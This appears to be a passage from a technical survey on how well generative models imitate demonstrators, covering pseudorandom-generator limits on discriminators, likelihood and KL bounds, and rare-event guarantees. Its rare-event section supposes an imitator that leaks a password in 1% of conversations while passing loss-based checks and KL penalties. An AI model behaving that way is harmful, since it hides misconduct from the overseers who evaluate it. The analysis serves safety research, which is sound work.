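A small ReLU network can compute each output of a local generator. For two signs x₁ and x₂, the product x₁x₂ equals |x₁ + x₂| − 1, and two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value. Any function of k signs is a weighted sum of products of them, so the network's size depends only on k. For k = 5, about 320 neurons per output are enough.

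Suppose a discriminator f of polynomial size has a gap that is not negligible. An attack on the pseudorandom generator needs a yes-or-no test, so we convert f's real-valued output into one by comparing it to a threshold t. The difference between f's two averages is the integral, over all t, of the difference between the probabilities that f exceeds t. Because f and the generator are both Lipschitz, f's outputs concentrate in a fairly narrow range. If the averages differ by 0.01 and nearly all outputs lie in a range of width 10, then for some threshold the probabilities differ by about 0.001. The test "f(x) > t" therefore has a noticeable advantage, and a polynomial-size circuit can compute it because the weights have polynomially many bits. Such a circuit would break the pseudorandom generator, so f cannot exist.

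To extend the result to continuous distributions, we first read the signs in blocks as binary digits. Twenty signs give a multiple of 2⁻²⁰ between 0 and 1, whose distribution is within about 10⁻⁶ of uniform in W1. We then pass these numbers through H. If a discriminator could tell the output from the target, we could use it after these two steps to tell the original signs from random ones.

To let the generator take Gaussian noise, we pass each input through a steep ramp that outputs −1 below −ξ and 1 above ξ, and rises linearly in between. Two ReLU neurons compute each ramp. With 50 inputs and ξ = 10⁻⁶, the chance that at least one input lands on the sloping part is at most 0.00004. Otherwise, the generator receives uniformly random signs.

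A steeper ramp gives the generator a larger Lipschitz constant. If that constant may grow only polynomially, the proof gives a gap below any chosen inverse polynomial, such as 1/m¹⁰. A negligible gap requires a ramp whose slope grows faster than any polynomial. If the input is random signs, the generator has no ramp, and the gap is negligible even with a polynomial Lipschitz constant.

### Fifty bits stretched to two hundred

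Chen and colleagues tested Goldreich's generator with 50 input bits and 200 output bits. Written with bits 0 and 1, their predicate is

x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ (x₄ AND x₅),

where ⊕ is addition modulo 2 (XOR).

The generator has at most 2⁵⁰ outputs among 2²⁰⁰ strings. A uniformly random string is one of these outputs with probability at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰, and a generated string always is, so TV is at least 1 − 2⁻¹⁵⁰. KL(generator‖uniform) is 200·ln 2 minus the generator's entropy, which is at most 50·ln 2, so this divergence is at least 150·ln 2, about 104 nats. KL(uniform‖generator) is infinite because the generator never produces most strings.

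The proof gives a lower bound of nearly 2 on W1, but counting nearby strings gives a much larger one. At most 2^144.4 strings differ from a given string in 40 or fewer positions, so the strings that close to any of the 2⁵⁰ outputs make up at most about 2% of the cube. Each remaining string differs from every output in at least 41 positions, which is a distance of at least 12.8. W1 is therefore above 12, while two independent random strings are typically 20 apart.

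The discriminators were fully connected networks with one to four hidden layers of 200 neurons each. The experimenters trained them with the usual GAN loss, shifted so that always answering ½ gives zero. On test data the loss stayed above zero for all four networks, so none did better than guessing.

This is weak evidence that no modest network could succeed, because the instance is easy to break. A distinguisher can start by guessing eight of the seed bits. Whenever a guessed bit feeds an output's AND, that output becomes an XOR of the remaining seed bits, up to a known constant. For a random choice of positions, this happens for about 59 of the 200 outputs. Only 42 seed bits remain unknown, so the guess determines the values of at least 17 independent XORs of these outputs. The generator's output matches all 17 values for the right guess. A uniform string matches them for at least one of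 the 256 possible guesses with probability at most 256/2¹⁷, or 0.2%.

A ReLU network with roughly a quarter of a million neurons could carry out all these checks in parallel and reach a gap above 0.99. The trained networks had at most 800 hidden neurons. We can't tell whether a network that small could distinguish the generator's output from the target distribution, since training may have failed to find one that does.

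This attack doesn't contradict the theorem, because it takes much more computation as the seed grows. Each guessed bit turns about 2d/m outputs into XORs, and the attack needs about m XORs, so it must guess about m²/(2d) bits. With 1,000 seed bits and the same stretch exponent (d = m^1.35), that is about 43 bits, or 9 trillion guesses.

### Attacks on Goldreich's generator

Tan and Vasudevan (2025), in *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions*, review what cryptographers know about this generator. O'Donnell and Witmer proved in 2014 that, for the predicate in the experiment, tests based on XORs and a broad class of methods based on semidefinite programming fail against up to m^1.499 outputs. Any five-input predicate becomes insecure at roughly m^1.5·log m outputs, so a longer stretch needs a predicate with more inputs. This predicate becomes insecure because an output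 equals x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ three quarters of the time. With about m^1.5 outputs, enough pairs share two of these three inputs, and the XOR of each such pair gives a noisy equation in only two seed bits. Efficient algorithms can solve systems of these equations.

Below that limit, the known attacks take subexponential time. Couteau and colleagues published one in 2018, and *Revisiting the Concrete Security of Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generator* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) made it faster. These attacks affect the choice of seed length, but the theorem requires only that no attack runs in polynomial time.

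A recent attack targets a different predicate, which XORs half its inputs and adds the majority vote of the other half. Some security assumptions require only that the seed positions form a good *expander*, meaning that any small group of outputs depends on almost as many different seed bits as possible. *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch* (Hair and Sahai, 2026) constructs good expanders for which a polynomial-time test breaks the generator with constant advantage. OpenAI's Codex found the main construction, following a strategy that Hair and Sahai suggested. The expanders have a hidden algebraic structure that random positions lack, so the attack does not apply to Goldreich's generator with random positions.

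*On the Common Bias of Majorities* (D'Antona, Méaux and Ünal, 2026) gives polynomial-time attacks on a related family. According to Hair and Sahai, these attacks apply when the number of inputs to the majority grows in proportion to the seed length, whereas in a local generator that number is fixed. D'Antona and colleagues also discuss other predicates that resist all known attacks.

Other recent work makes the assumption more plausible. Tan and Vasudevan proved that, for every predicate, an efficient test that distinguishes the outputs from random can be turned into an efficient algorithm that recovers a valid seed from a longer output. So if recovering seeds is hard, the generator with shorter output is pseudorandom. A generator with random positions can satisfy the definition only in a weak form, because two outputs use the same positions in the same order with small but non-negligible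 probability. Applebaum and Kachlon had earlier shown how to turn such a weak local generator into a strong one with a larger k.

In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT on n variables takes time 2^(δn) for some δ > 0. Recovering a seed is a problem of the same type, since each output bit restricts k seed bits. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent of the running time as about n·log log n/√(log n), so the running time is still far from polynomial. The guessing attack above is already much faster for generators with polynomial stretch. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) proposes relying instead on an older conjecture, that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0. The theorem of Chen and colleagues does not need this conjecture either.

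### Circuit lower bounds

Chen and colleagues showed that it would be extremely hard to prove, without a cryptographic assumption, that a particular generator fools neural networks. This holds even for discriminators of constant depth with only slightly more neurons than inputs.

A *threshold gate* outputs one of two values depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a limit. Two ReLU neurons can imitate such a gate, so any threshold circuit is also a discriminator of about the same size and depth. Suppose an explicit generator turns m uniform numbers into d numbers, with d at least a constant times m·log m, and we could prove that no network of a given size and depth can distinguish its output from uniform numbers. Writing each input with about log m bits and pushing each output to −1 or 1 with a ramp would then give a generator from bits to bits that provably fools threshold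 circuits. Its seed has about m·log m bits, which is why d must be larger than that.

The problem is to decide whether a given string is a possible output of this generator, when the string is drawn from the generator half the time and uniformly the other half. A circuit that answered correctly noticeably more than half the time would distinguish the generator from uniform, so no threshold circuit of the given size can do it. A seed that produces the string is a short proof that the answer is yes, so we would have an explicit NP problem that is hard on average for these circuits.

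Researchers know very few such lower bounds. In 1997 Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved that a threshold circuit of depth D needs at least n^(1+cθ^(−D)) wires to compute whether the number of ones among n bits is odd, where c > 0 and θ > 1 are constants. The exponent approaches 1 exponentially fast as the depth grows. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) lists superlinear lower bounds on the number of gates only for depths 2 and 3. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes proving a superpolynomial lower bound for constant depth as a central open problem.

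Chen and colleagues add that a proof for networks of depth D and size d^(1+exp(−D^0.99)) would separate TC⁰, the problems that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, from NC¹, the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth with two-input gates can solve. But the theorem they cite, by Lijie Chen and Roei Tell, covers only certain NC¹-complete problems, and the problem constructed here need not be one of them. A lower bound slightly above linear isn't enough to separate the two classes. In November 2026 OpenAI proved one for testing whether a list contains a repeated element, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) carried it over to circuits with two-input gates. This problem is still in TC⁰, because it can be solved by comparing all pairs. The safer conclusion is that a proof would give a new average-case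 lower bound, which would already be a major advance.

Unconditional proofs exist for weaker tests. *Exponential Correlation Bounds for Polynomials* (2026) constructs pseudorandom functions that fool constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates. Polynomial-size circuits of this kind can't compute a majority vote, but a small ReLU network can, so we can conclude little about neural discriminators from this result.

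### Diffusion and language models

Diffusion models, which have no discriminator, learn the *score*, the gradient of the log density of the data with noise added, and use it to turn noise into samples step by step. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) shows that they face cryptographic limits too. Its example, a distribution called Gaussian pancakes, looks like a standard Gaussian in every direction except a secret one, along which the probability lies in thin, evenly spaced layers. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, no efficient algorithm can tell its samples from Gaussian noise. Accurate score estimates would reveal the layers, so no efficient method can produce them from samples if the assumptions hold.

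The consequences differ from those of the GAN theorem. Gaussian noise is close to the pancakes in W1 because the layers are close together, but its TV distance from them is close to 1 because the layers occupy only a small fraction of the space. A diffusion model that learned only the Gaussian would pass every efficient test and have a small W1 error, yet miss the layers completely.

*DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* (2025) shows that estimating scores can be hard even for ordinary mixtures of Gaussians. For mixtures with slightly more than √d components in d dimensions, an efficient method that estimated the scores with an error below about 1/√(d·log d) would give an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems that researchers believe to be hard.

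Cryptographic hardness in one learning task does not always carry over to sampling. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026), on language generation, constructs a class of Boolean functions that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn online if one-way functions exist. In online learning, the learner predicts labels one at a time and has to make few mistakes. Learning to generate samples for the same class takes only polynomial time.

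### Whether training would find such a generator

Chen and colleagues concede that ordinary GAN training is quite unlikely to produce their generator. They built it by hand, and their experiment trained only the discriminators. Training might favour generators that learn the target, but this defence, like the one against memorisation, relies on training and not on the neural-net distance. Restricting G is another defence. The theorem for invertible generators excludes this construction because the ramps map almost all Gaussian inputs to −1 or 1.

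The objection no longer applies if we swap the roles. Because a neural-net distance is symmetric, the demonstrator's outputs can come from the pseudorandom generator while the imitator produces fair coin flips. Training easily finds this imitator, and no efficient discriminator can tell the two apart well enough to improve the imitator. This requires the demonstrator to behave pseudorandomly in some respect, as a person who holds a secret key might.

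### When indistinguishability is enough

Chen and colleagues raise a deeper objection to their own result. If no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the generator from the target, then the generator's samples should work as well as the target's for people and for any later application that runs in polynomial time. Closeness in W1 or TV may therefore be a stricter goal than anyone needs.

They take this idea from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which studies predictors that assign each individual a probability of some outcome, such as whether a patient recovers. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) gives the basic definition. We draw an individual at random and then draw the outcome either from nature or from the predictor. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable, for a chosen class of tests and a tolerance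 ε, if each test's probability of accepting the pair of individual and outcome differs by at most ε between the two cases. Dwork and colleagues conclude that observations cannot efficiently refute such a predictor. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) similarly argues for defining information relative to an observer with limited computing power.

If a generator fools every efficient discriminator, then any polynomial-time application that gives each sample a score between 0 and 1 will have nearly the same average score when the generator replaces the target, because the application is itself an efficient discriminator. Repeated use adds little, since a discriminator that uses n samples has at most n times the largest advantage on one sample. Like a TV bound, the guarantee also covers harmful acts that nobody thought to list, but only if some efficient check would recognise them.

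Proving the guarantee for all efficient tests also seems out of reach, given its connection to circuit lower bounds.

Users with much more computing power are one exception. If a company used the 200-bit strings from the experiment as encryption keys, an attacker could try all 2⁵⁰ seeds instead of 2²⁰⁰ keys. At a billion seeds per second, this would take 13 days, and the guessing attack is far faster. Someone who collected about 40 million keys would probably find two identical ones. Longer seeds prevent both problems today, but a faster algorithm discovered later could expose existing samples.

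Users who hold extra information are another exception. Hair and Sahai use their expanders to build an encryption scheme that relies on this. They hide the rows of a structured matrix among random rows and publish the result. To encrypt a 0, the sender combines the columns of the public matrix at random and adds noise. To encrypt a 1, the sender draws a uniformly random string. Under their assumptions, no efficient observer can tell the two kinds of message apart. The recipient, who knows which rows are structured, runs a polynomial-time test on those positions and recovers the bit with a very small chance of error.

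## Long sequences and rare events

A conversation or a computer program is one sample, but its author writes it step by step, with each step depending on the earlier ones. An imitator can be nearly right at every step and still be easy to distinguish from the author over the whole sequence.

### How small differences add up

Let x = (x₁, …, x_T) be a sequence of T steps. Its probability under p is the product of the probabilities of each step given the steps before it, and the same holds for q. The log density ratio is therefore a sum of T terms, one per step. Averaging this sum under p gives the chain rule for KL:

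KL(p‖q) = Σ_t E_p[ KL( p(x_t | earlier steps) ‖ q(x_t | earlier steps) ) ]

The earlier steps come from the demonstrator, so KL(p‖q) ignores how the imitator behaves in situations that only the imitator gets into.

Suppose the demonstrator flips a fair coin and the imitator flips one with heads probability 0.57. For one flip, KL(p‖q) is about 0.01 nats and TV is 0.07, so an observer who sees a single flip names the right coin 53.5% of the time. After 1,000 independent flips, KL is 9.9 nats and TV is about 0.97. The fair coin gives about 500 heads and the other about 570, each with a standard deviation of about 16, so more than 535 heads come up about 1% of the time with the fair coin and 99% of the time with the other.

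To guarantee a TV of at most 0.1 over 1,000 steps through Pinsker's inequality, the average KL per step has to be at most 0.00002 nats.

A discriminator can easily miss this accumulation. If it outputs the fraction of heads, its gap is 0.07 at any sequence length, while TV approaches 1 as the sequence gets longer. For 1,000 flips, the log density ratio is a constant minus 282 times the fraction of heads, so its variation norm is 282. This norm grows in proportion to the length. The KL bound is still exact, since 282 × 0.07 is 19.7, the true symmetrised KL. But to guarantee a TV of at most 0.1, the gap would have to be below 0.00014. The same problem arises whenever the functions in F have outputs between 0 and 1, because the variation norm is then at least the difference between the largest and smallest log density ratio, which usually widens as sequences get longer.

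If p and q are both Markov chains, in which each step depends only on the one before, the chain rule implies that the KL between whole sequences is at most the sum of the KLs between neighbouring pairs of steps. Small discriminators that each see two steps can then replace one that sees the whole sequence. For divergences that restrict the discriminator, Birmpa and Hall prove a weaker result. It compares the smallest values that the global and local training objectives can reach, which justifies training with local discriminators but does not bound the distance between the demonstrator and a particular imitator.

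### Models that predict one token at a time

Language models are *autoregressive*: they output a probability for each possible next token, given the tokens so far. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For two such models,

log p(x) − log q(x) = Σ_t log p(x_t | earlier tokens) − Σ_t log q(x_t | earlier tokens).

A network that runs both models and subtracts their total log-probabilities computes the log-likelihood ratio, and it is about twice the size of one model. If F contains all such networks for pairs of models in G, the symmetrised KL is at most d_F. Invertible generators needed a special construction for this, but these models already compute their densities. The bound also holds for a model that memorises its training data, because F includes networks that contain a copy of that model.

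The demonstrator must also be a model in G, and some text that is easy to produce has no small autoregressive model. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of sentences that state a large number and then its prime factors. A program can write these by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that writes from left to right has to factor the number, which researchers believe is infeasible for large enough primes.

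The bound has little practical use, because developers can train such models on likelihood directly. Training minimises the next-token loss, which is the average of −log q per token on the demonstrator's text. The difference between two models' held-out losses, multiplied by the length of the text, is their difference in KL(p‖q), so developers can tell which model is closer to the demonstrator without a discriminator. The loss does not show how close either model is, because it includes the demonstrator's own entropy, which is usually unknown. At a loss of 2.00 nats per token, the KL over 1,000 tokens is 10 nats if the entropy is 1.99 and 100 nats if it is 1.90.

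Lowering the loss also makes the model harder to tell from real text, even for tests that training never uses. Cao and Vempala consider a test that reads the beginning of a text and the next k tokens, and outputs 1 if the continuation looks like the model's. Let α be the test's advantage, averaged over all positions in texts of n tokens. We can improve the model by multiplying the probability of every continuation that the test flags by e^(−α) and rescaling. Since neighbouring windows overlap, we do this only at every k-th position, with the best of the k possible starting points. The KL falls by at least α²n/(4k), which is 0.25 nats for n = 1,000, k = 10 and α = 0.1. So if a model has the lowest loss in a class that contains its improved version, no such test can have a positive advantage.

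For recurrent networks, Cao and Vempala turn this into a guarantee against all tests of bounded size. The required network size does not depend on the length of the text, but the running time can be enormous. For k = 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, with constants set to 1, their bound on it is about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the running time of the test. They assume that training finds the lowest loss for each network size.

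Two distributions over texts can be hard to tell apart with any test on short windows but easy to tell apart on whole texts. For the two coins, the best test has an advantage of 0.18 on ten flips and 0.97 on 1,000 flips.

### Likelihood guarantees for whole sequences

Researchers in imitation learning have studied the same question for agents that act in an environment. In *behaviour cloning*, a learner fits the demonstrator's action at each step of recorded sequences. Older analyses counted mistakes per step. Because one mistake can lead to a situation the demonstrator never faced, where the learner makes more mistakes, the number of sequences needed in these analyses grew with the square of the sequence length.

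Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that training on log loss can avoid this. Minimising log loss over all steps is the same as maximum likelihood on whole sequences. Their bound uses the squared Hellinger distance H², the sum of (√p(x) − √q(x))² over all sequences x, which lies between 0 and 2. If the learner chooses from M candidates that include the demonstrator and sees n sequences, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

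H² ≤ 2 × log(M/δ) / n.

The bound does not involve the length of the sequences. With a million candidates, 10,000 sequences and δ = 0.01, H² is at most 0.0037. TV is at most H, so it is at most 0.061.

This is compatible with the coin example, because longer sequences also give the learner more information. The log-likelihood of a single sequence of 1,000 fair flips is on average 9.9 nats higher under the fair coin than under the biased one, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 20,000. Per-step errors large enough to matter over a whole sequence are therefore detectable from the training data.

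The bound requires that M not grow with the length, which is plausible if the model uses the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. M can still be huge. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has a log M of about 22 million, so the guarantee above would need about 12 billion sequences. In simulations of a walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the episode.

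If no candidate equals the demonstrator, minimizing log loss can select a candidate far from the demonstrator in TV even when another is close. Suppose the demonstrator flips a fair coin in 99% of sessions and produces only heads in the other 1%, and the candidates are all coins with a fixed heads probability. The fair coin is within a TV of 0.01 of the demonstrator. But minimizing log loss, which is the same as maximum likelihood, matches the overall frequency of heads and selects the coin with heads probability 0.505. The TV between that coin and the demonstrator is about 0.13 for sessions of 1,000 flips and 0.89 for sessions of 100,000.

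*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that this weakness is general. If the best candidate has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the demonstrator, log loss can return one with a squared distance of order ε²T. No objective that adds up a loss for each token can avoid a factor of order T in the worst case. The ρ-estimator keeps the factor constant, but like adversarial training it requires solving a min-max problem, which makes it impractical. For a simple class of autoregressive models, the paper also shows, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm achieves certain factors that grow more slowly than every power of T. Discriminators could therefore help when the demonstrator is outside G, but an efficient method is unlikely to remove the dependence on length altogether.

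### Adversarial imitation

In generative adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator compares the states and actions that the demonstrator and the imitator produce. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) bounds the neural-net distance between their state-action distributions by three terms: the smallest distance that any available imitator reaches on the samples, the amount by which training misses this minimum, and a sampling error.

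Let r be the reward that measures how well the imitator does its task. If r is a constant plus a weighted sum of discriminators, the imitator's shortfall in total reward is at most

(variation norm of r) × (effective length) × (the bound on the distance),

where the effective length is the number of steps that count after discounting later rewards. Xu and colleagues point out the same trade-off as in the KL bound with the compatibility coefficient: a smaller F lowers the sampling error but can raise the variation norm of r.

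Even with a good F, rare actions and dependence between steps remain uncontrolled. With a million state-action pairs, discriminator outputs between −1 and 1, and 95% confidence, the sampling error includes a term of 0.023, so the bound cannot rule out a harmful action that the imitator takes in one step out of a hundred. The discriminator also receives only one step at a time, so unless the state includes what happened earlier, it cannot distinguish a fair coin from one that strictly alternates between heads and tails.

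Xu and colleagues also found that the worst-case shortfall grows with the square of the effective length for behaviour cloning, but linearly for adversarial imitation. This comparison assumes that adversarial training makes a strong divergence such as JS small, which a small neural-net distance does not guarantee. Foster and colleagues later proved that growth is also linear for log-loss behaviour cloning when the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, adversarial imitation did better over long horizons when there were only three demonstrations, and behaviour cloning was competitive when there were many.

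### Events the demonstrator almost never causes

Let A be an event that the demonstrator causes very rarely, such as leaking a password at some point in a conversation. We want to bound q(A) given p(A). We already know that q(A) ≤ p(A) + TV. For the other distances, we record only whether A happens. This turns p and q into two coins, and discarding the remaining information cannot increase KL or Hellinger distance. If KL(q‖p) = K, then

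K ≥ q(A)·ln( q(A)/p(A) ) + (1 − q(A))·ln( (1 − q(A))/(1 − p(A)) ).

The right-hand side is at least q(A)·ln(1/p(A)) − ln 2, because the entropy of a coin is at most ln 2 and −ln(1 − p(A)) is never negative. This gives the second row of the table. With the order of the KL reversed and p(A) = 0, the inequality becomes K ≥ −ln(1 − q(A)), which gives the third row. The last column uses KL = 0.02, with TV = 0.1 and H² = 0.02, the largest values allowed by Pinsker's inequality and by H² ≤ KL.

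| Known distance | Bound on q(A) | p(A) = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| TV | p(A) + TV | 0.10 |
| KL(q‖p) = K | (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p(A)) | 0.052 |
| KL(p‖q) = K | 1 − e^(−K), if p(A) = 0 | 0.020 |
| H² | (√p(A) + H)² | 0.020 |

The ln 2 makes the second row loose when K is small. Solving the inequality numerically gives 0.0029, far below the other values.

Only the bound from KL(q‖p) tends to zero as A becomes rarer at a fixed distance. If the demonstrator never causes A and KL(q‖p) is finite, the imitator never causes it either. But the bound tightens only logarithmically as p(A) falls, and it loosens as KL accumulates over a sequence. With K = 9.9 and p(A) = 10⁻⁶, it allows q(A) to be 0.77.

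Likelihood training targets the other order, KL(p‖q), and the bound in the third row is exact. An imitator that copies the demonstrator perfectly in 99% of conversations and leaks a password in the other 1% has a KL(p‖q) of 0.01. If each conversation is 1,000 tokens long, this raises the next-token loss by 0.00001 nats per token, which an evaluator could easily miss.

The order of the arguments also matters when developers train a language model further by reinforcement learning and penalise its KL divergence from the original model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that this penalty uses the order that keeps unlikely acts unlikely. A limit on TV would be much worse, since an agent could use the whole allowance to make the most harmful act more likely. But the original model only imitates people, and KL has no triangle inequality.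 If people never leak the password and the original model does so in 1% of conversations, an agent that also leaks it in 1% incurs no penalty for this, although its KL divergence from people is infinite. Cohen and colleagues also proved that a limit on KL divergence from even an ideal Bayesian imitator can allow such acts in unfamiliar situations, because the imitator cannot rule out simple behaviour that it has had no chance to observe.

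An imitator can obtain the better order by asking for help. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it. With the remaining probability θ, it lets the demonstrator act. If the true demonstrator is in the set, the total probability of any action is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's, so each step adds at most θ to KL(q‖p). Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is finite, so KL(q‖p) over t steps grows at most like t^(2/3).

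In a simulated travel agency, this imitator asked for help in about 490 of 32,768 steps and never lost a client. The proven bound exceeds 10¹⁷ nats at those settings, which is too large to be useful. The theory also requires the set of models to contain the demonstrator exactly.

### Bounds that depend on how rare the event is

For events that F can detect, an IPM gives the same kind of additive bound as TV, so a d_F of 0.01 allows a one-in-a-million event to become about 10,000 times as likely. The IPM measures only the largest gap over functions in F, and the function with that gap may reflect something common, such as answer length.

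Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, replace the single number with a curve. For each level a, the *integral probability boundary* g(a) is the largest average under q among the functions in F whose average under p is at most a. Every f in F then satisfies

E_q[f] ≤ g( E_p[f] ).

When F contains all functions with values between 0 and 1, g is the standard curve in statistics that gives the highest detection rate any test between p and q can achieve at each false-alarm rate.

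A common way to improve a model's answers is to draw N of them and keep the one that a reward function scores highest. Kulynych and Asoodeh proved that an event with probability a before this selection has probability at most 1 − (1 − a)^N after it, and that no smaller bound holds for every event if the scores never tie. With N = 10, an event of probability one in a million becomes at most ten times as likely. The KL divergence between the new answers and the original ones can be as high as 1.4, and Pinsker's inequality then guarantees only that the event's probability rises by at most 84 percentage points. The inequality for KL(q‖p) above is tighter, but it still allows a probability of about 0.1.

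To estimate the curve from samples, we can train several discriminators, each with a different penalty λ on its average under p. Let h(λ) be the largest value of E_q[f] − λ·E_p[f] over F. For every λ ≥ 0,

E_q[f] ≤ h(λ) + λ·E_p[f].

If F is closed under f → 1 − f, setting λ = 1 gives the usual IPM bound. If h(100) is 10⁻⁵, an event in F with p(A) = 10⁻⁶ has q(A) of at most 0.00011. But it is hard to show from data that h(λ) is this small. Ruling out a rate of 10⁻⁵ for even one event takes hundreds of thousands of samples from q, and any error in the average under p is multiplied by 100. The search gap also remains, because a discriminator that misses the best function underestimates h(λ), which can make the bound false.

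Kulynych and Asoodeh tested the method on census records from California and a synthetic copy, with 2,042 groups defined by combinations of characteristics such as age, sex and income. For the smallest groups, the bounds on how common a group is in the real data were up to 500 times tighter than those from an IPM.

The Wasserstein bound does not tighten when a function's average under p is near a boundary. Adding a constant to a 1-Lipschitz function leaves it 1-Lipschitz, so we can shift the function with the largest gap between its averages under q and p to have any average a under p. Its average under q is then a + W1, so the largest possible average under q equals the additive bound for every a.

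## Why human demonstrators rarely meet the conditions

The bounds on KL and TV need most or all of five things: a demonstrator inside G or close to it, a log density ratio that exists and stays moderate, a class F that approximates this ratio, enough samples, and a successful search for the discriminator. Theorists can meet all five conditions when the demonstrator is a Gaussian or a small network. When the demonstrator is a person who writes letters, fixes bugs or decides on applications, it is easier to ensure that the ratio exists than to meet the other conditions.

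### A positive probability for every text

A language model uses a softmax to turn its score for each possible next token into a probability. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so no token gets probability zero and q(x) is positive for every text x. Unlike the infinite KL between two surfaces, KL(p‖q) is therefore finite for texts of limited length, whatever the person writes.

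Sampling can undo this, because many applications draw only from the likeliest tokens, for example the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. If each token a person writes has a 1% chance of being an excluded one, the chance that a 1,000-token text by this person contains none is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. The truncated model can then produce almost none of the 1,000-token texts the person would write, so TV is nearly 1 and KL(p‖q) is infinite.

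KL(q‖p) is finite only if the person could have written everything the model writes. People mistype, quote and paste, so giving every string a positive probability under p is defensible. But nobody can estimate that probability for a string that no one has written.

The density ratio therefore exists, but it can be very large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and scores that span 30 units, the log ratio can reach about 41 nats per token. Typical values are far smaller, but over 1,000 tokens it would not be unusual for the log ratio to differ by 100 nats between two texts. Its variation norm is then at least 100 for discriminators with outputs between 0 and 1. With a norm of 100, a discriminator accuracy of 51% (a gap of 0.02) still allows a symmetrised KL of up to 2 and a TV of up to 0.71.

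### No family known to contain the person

Nobody has described a family of distributions and given a reason to think that a person's writing belongs to it. The condition is much easier to meet when the demonstrator is a language model, as in Chi and colleagues, because a large enough class of transformers contains that model exactly. The KL bound of Bai and colleagues for a demonstrator outside G requires knowing the form of log p, which nobody knows for a person.

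For a demonstrator outside G, the TV bound is twice the smallest TV to any member plus d_F, so it is informative only if some member of G lies within a TV of ½ of the person. This TV is measured over whole texts, where small differences per token add up. A gap of 0.01 nats per token allows a TV of at most 0.22 over ten tokens, but the same gap gave the two coins of the previous section a TV of 0.97 over 1,000 flips. Even in a class as large as language models, a member that close to the person is plausible for a one-line reply but doubtful for a ten-page report.

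### One response per situation

A person meets most situations only once. Suppose an official approves half of 10,000 applications, either by tossing a coin for each one or by applying a fixed rule that depends on fine details of the file. With one decision per file, nobody can tell from the data which method the official used unless F contains something close to the rule. An imitator that tosses a coin matches the official exactly in the first case. In the second, the TV distance between them is ½ and KL(official ‖ imitator) is log 2 on every decision.

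Asking the official again does not settle the matter, because an official who remembers the file is in a new situation. Repetition works better for surveys. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and built a language-model agent from each transcript. The agents matched their subjects' answers on a standard social survey 85% as well as the subjects reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

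Much of what shapes a response is also invisible to the imitator. Write x for what the imitator sees, y for the response and h for everything else that influences it, such as memories, private conversations and mood. For any imitator q that sees only x,

average over h of KL( p(y|x,h) ‖ q(y|x) ) = KL( p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x) ) + I(y; h | x).

The last term is the mutual information between response and hidden context, and no choice of q reduces it. If a shared memory determines which of eight equally likely restaurants a person suggests, the term is log 8, about 2.1 nats. A friend who shares the memory would notice a wrong suggestion, but a stranger would not.

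Small experiments show this difference between judges. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), models imitated one volunteer's replies, using the volunteer's private messages as data. Five strangers picked the simulated replies as readily as the real ones. Seven acquaintances picked the real replies significantly more often than those from the best simulation (p = 0.006). *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned small open models on a person's writing and added a memory of the person's messages. Participants mistook these models for the person in 44% of conversations, compared with 25% for the best method that used only prompting.

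In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) put a system built on ten years of one author's messages into a chat with that author and asked 20 friends and colleagues which was real. Thirteen were right. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 43% to 82%, so the result is consistent with both guessing and 80% accuracy. The game also assigned a topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, to keep the judges from simply asking what they had given the author for a birthday. Such questions would have been their best test.

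A model that matches a population well can still predict individuals poorly. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a less favorable result by Peng and colleagues, who ran 19 preregistered studies with "digital twins", models given more than 500 of a participant's own survey answers. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' responses correlated with those of the corresponding participants at only r = 0.20.

### Which texts are close to each other

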